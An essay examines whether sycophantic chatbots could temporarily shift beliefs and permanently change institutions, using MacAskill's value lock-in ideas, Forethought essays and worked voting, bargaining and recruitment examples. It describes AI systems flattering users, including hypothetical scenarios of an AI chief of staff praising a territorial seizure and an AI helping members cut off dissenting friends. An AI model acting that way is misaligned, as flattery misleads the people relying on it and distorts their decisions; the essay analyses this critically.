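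Outside views are easier to provide. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged evidence about the death penalty less one-sidedly when they considered how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way. Telling them to be fair didn't help. TWiT.tv recommends similar habits to chatbot users, such as asking for an assessment before giving their own opinion, asking for the case against themselves, or telling the story as if it were about two other people. These habits are sensible, but they rely on users already suspecting that they might be wrong. A chatbot could instead offer the sister's point of view unasked, or suggest talking to someone who knows them both. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on quarrels, advises people not to use AI as a substitute for other people in such matters.

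Monitoring could show a company whether its correction was working, though it wouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The measure Qiu and colleagues used is poorly suited to flattery, because flattery can make people more certain without narrowing the range of their ideas. A company would learn more by privately asking a random sample of users every few months what they think about a few subjects and how sure they are. It would have to keep surveying people who had left for other products, because otherwise it could mistake the departure of its most convinced users for their recovery.

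## Could a temporary shift in belief have permanent effects?

Even if people's beliefs recover, the laws they voted for in the meantime may still be in force. This possibility particularly concerns longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. A mistaken belief that fades in ten years could still matter for centuries if people act on it when making a decision that later generations can't easily undo.

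### Why some periods might matter more than others

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. He is especially worried about value lock-in, in which one set of values stays dominant for an extremely long time. *What is lock-in* mentions one of his examples, from ancient China. During the Hundred Schools of Thought period, Confucians competed with several rival schools. The Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, which dominated official thinking for most of the next two thousand years.

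MacAskill would rather avoid value lock-in than choose which values to lock in, writing that "transparently removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity tends to follow periods when society is easy to shape.

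*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how the glass could set harder than it ever has. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once people's uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. By this definition, a belief can cause lock-in without lasting, as long as it survives until the decision. (Qiu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for ideas or beliefs that themselves become dominant and persist.)

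MacAskill developed the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects events this century to settle roughly a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. He also thinks the decisive moment could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. Leaders who could secure power for only 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

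Both 2022 works came out before ChatGPT, and *Persistent Path-Dependence* doesn't mention sycophancy. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) discuss it in *The importance of AI character*. In one scenario, a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country, and an AI chief of staff praises the plan as brave and starts work on it. In another, a church encourages its members to use an AI that never challenges their faith and helps them cut off friends who disagree. MacAskill and Davidson also warn that competition may push companies towards sycophantic models.

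None of these works argues that flattery could temporarily shift a whole population's beliefs and so permanently change its institutions. An argument for that conclusion would need four premises:

1. For a time, important institutions are unusually easy to change.
2. During that time, flattery distorts what people believe or how sure they are.
3. The distortion changes at least one major decision about those institutions.
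4. The institutions become hard to change before people reverse the decision.

MacAskill and other longtermist writers argue that institutions may be open to change now and rigid later. Experiments with chatbots modestly support the claim that flattery distorts beliefs. The claim that this distortion changes a major decision is the weakest, since nobody has documented a case.

### How a belief could leave something behind

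The simplest way a temporary shift in belief could have permanent effects is through a law that is easier to pass than to repeal. Flattery that only strengthens people's existing opinions could still change who votes. Suppose a country of 1,000 voters is deciding by simple majority whether to add a clause to its constitution, and 480 people want the clause while 520 don't. If 60% of each side votes, the clause loses by 312 to 288. But if its supporters use chatbots more than its opponents do and become surer of themselves, so that 70% of them vote while opponents' turnout stays at 60%, the clause wins by 336 to 312.

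The company then corrects its chatbot, and turnout among supporters falls back to 60%. But repeal requires two-thirds of the votes, and opponents can win only 52%. The clause stays in force, even though most people have opposed it all along and everyone's confidence has returned to what it would have been without exposure to the sycophantic chatbot.

Flattery could also affect a law through the few people who write it. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to draft legislation and advise political leaders. If an official asks a sycophantic model about a favourite clause, the model might praise it instead of pointing out loopholes.

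North Carolina's Eugenics Board outlasted the belief that led to its creation. The state set up the board in 1933 to approve the sterilisation of people whom officials considered mentally ill or "feebleminded". Many scientists then thought that such conditions were largely inherited. Eugenics had lost most of its scientific support by the end of the Second World War, yet the board continued until the 1970s and approved most of its operations after 1945. By then, its supporters had begun to justify sterilisation as a way to reduce welfare spending. The board was eventually abolished, about 30 years after eugenics lost most of its scientific support, but this did not reverse the roughly 7,600 sterilisations carried out under the state's programme.

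A temporary shift in belief could also have permanent effects by influencing the values that companies write into AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is meant to apply only up to three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives several reasons why such choices could last much longer. A company has tested its current model's behaviour in billions of conversations, so any large change brings unfamiliar risks. Software developers build products that depend on that behaviour, and users object when it changes, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

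Public expectations could also become hard to change. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people don't yet have firm views on how AI should behave, and that the first models they encounter will influence what they expect. People used to a chatbot that takes their side in an argument with their sister might see one that mentions her point of view as disloyal. If companies then wrote their principles for AI behaviour to suit these customers, the same principles might later govern far more powerful systems. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that today's decisions about AI character could set precedents for superintelligence.

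Rewriting the principles might not be enough. Forethought describes experiments in which researchers trained one model on another's answers. The new model picked up the older one's favourable view of something, even though the researchers had tried to filter out answers expressing that view. The essay suggests that companies can probably train away narrow, easily noticed behaviours but may find broad attitudes much harder to change.

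Schools could also preserve a belief. Suppose an education ministry approves a civics textbook while flattery is distorting public debate, and schools use it for ten years. A child who reads it at age 10 in its final year of use could still be voting 70 years later. Textbooks probably preserve beliefs less well than constitutions do, because a ministry can replace a textbook without a two-thirds majority and children also learn from people who disagree with the book.

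Finally, people brought together by flattery may recruit others after the flattery stops. Suppose the forum for people who have cut off their relatives has 1,000 members when the company corrects its chatbot. Each year it loses 10% of its members and recruits new ones equal to 12%. After 20 years it has about 1,490 members, only about 120 of them from the original group. The forum could continue even if all the original members changed their minds. If it recruited only 8% a year, it would shrink to about 670 members over the same period.

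*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes MacAskill on several ways a culture can gain influence, including immigration, population growth and doing well in a new environment. A culture can gain influence in any of these ways even after the original cause of its beliefs is gone.

### Would later generations undo the effects?

The most common objection is that such effects fade. People die, and their children seldom share all their values. Over four decades, East Germans came to prefer a strong state, but even that preference seemed likely to fade within one or two generations. People also reform institutions that work badly. The United States added a ban on alcohol to its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, even though repeal required the approval of three-quarters of the states. Very few decisions from a thousand years ago still determine how people live,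 so a few years of flattering chatbots seem unlikely to have permanent effects.

However, reform depends on enough people wanting it at the same time. Prohibition encouraged organised crime and cost the government tax revenue, so opposition to it grew. If a law's harm is harder to see, opposition could stay at 52% indefinitely.

MacAskill mainly replies that the causes of past change may not continue. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that death has limited how long any ruler's values could last, but an AI needn't age, and people may eventually live much longer. People might also choose the values of the AI systems, and even the children, that succeed them. A world government would have no foreign rivals to force it to change. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

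The comparison shows that society could settle after a long history of change, but not that it ever will. MacAskill's case relies on technologies that don't yet exist and on people using them to hold on to power. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Without the technologies MacAskill describes, flattery's effects on institutions might last for decades, as North Carolina's board did, but probably not forever.

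### Would the errors cancel out?

Another objection, specific to sycophancy, is that flattery pushes people towards whatever they already think, so its effects can cancel out in the average. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves this. If flattery moved each of a million people about 10 points in a random direction, the average would typically move only about 0.01 points.

This also makes MacAskill's argument hard to apply to flattery. For an event to matter in the way he describes, it must be one that could have gone differently, its effects must last, and it must change how good we should expect the future to be. Flattery might decide a referendum and still fail the last condition, because nobody could have predicted which side it would help or whether that side's victory would make the future better.

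But errors cancel out only when many people decide. If five people each misjudge something by about 10 points in a random direction, their average will typically be wrong by about 4.5 points. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill and the host, Rob Wiblin, agreed that only a few people, even at the leading companies, are primarily responsible for their AI's personality. If a head of state relies on a flattering adviser, other people's errors won't cancel out theirs.

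Even when the errors cancel, people may be less able to reach a compromise. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 seats in a new upper house. If they can't agree, they will hold an election in which the winner gets all 100 seats, and each party considers fighting that election as bad as losing 8 seats.

| | Each party is realistic | Flattery has made each party surer |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's estimate of its chance of winning | 50% | 60% |
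| Party B's estimate of its chance of winning | 50% | 60% |
| Average estimate of A's chance | 50% | 50% |
| Fewest seats each party will accept | 42 | 52 |
| Seats needed for a deal | 84 | 104 |

Parties with realistic expectations can easily agree on how to split the 100 seats. Overconfident parties would need 104 seats between them to both accept a deal, so they fight the election and one of them ends up with nothing. The average estimate of A's chance of winning is 50% in both cases, because when the parties are overconfident, A puts its own chance at 60% and B puts A's chance at 40%.

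Flattery also made people less willing to make amends in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. It is unclear whether this extends to politics. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, consulting a chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

Opposite errors that cancel out on average don't restore shared facts either. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a hypothetical 2028 in which Americans on the left, right and centre typically use different AIs. Suppose half of a town is certain that a dam is safe and the other half is certain that it isn't. The average belief is the same as if everyone were unsure, but people who are unsure would probably pay for an inspection. People who are certain may see no need for one, and may not trust an inspector the other side chose.

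Failed negotiations and missed inspections are also easier to predict than the winner of a referendum. The strongest argument for a lasting effect is therefore that flattery, even if it favours no particular opinion, could make people worse at settling disagreements when they have unusually important ones to settle.

### What if other influences are much larger?

Wars, recessions, politicians and parents all influence what people believe, and flattery may be minor by comparison. Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. If a referendum were equally likely to end anywhere from a 20-point defeat to a 20-point victory, changing the margin by 1 point would reverse the outcome about one time in 40.

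A small influence can still decide a close vote, and larger influences don't necessarily cancel it. It may also be easier to remove than a larger influence such as a recession, which no company can prevent. OpenAI replaced its most flattering model within days. MacAskill and Davidson argue more generally that some changes to an AI's character could greatly benefit society at almost no cost to the company.

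Legislators could also protect against beliefs that turn out to be temporary by giving laws an expiry date. If the constitutional clause had needed a fresh majority after ten years, it would have lost by 312 to 288, because its supporters' extra confidence would have been gone by then.
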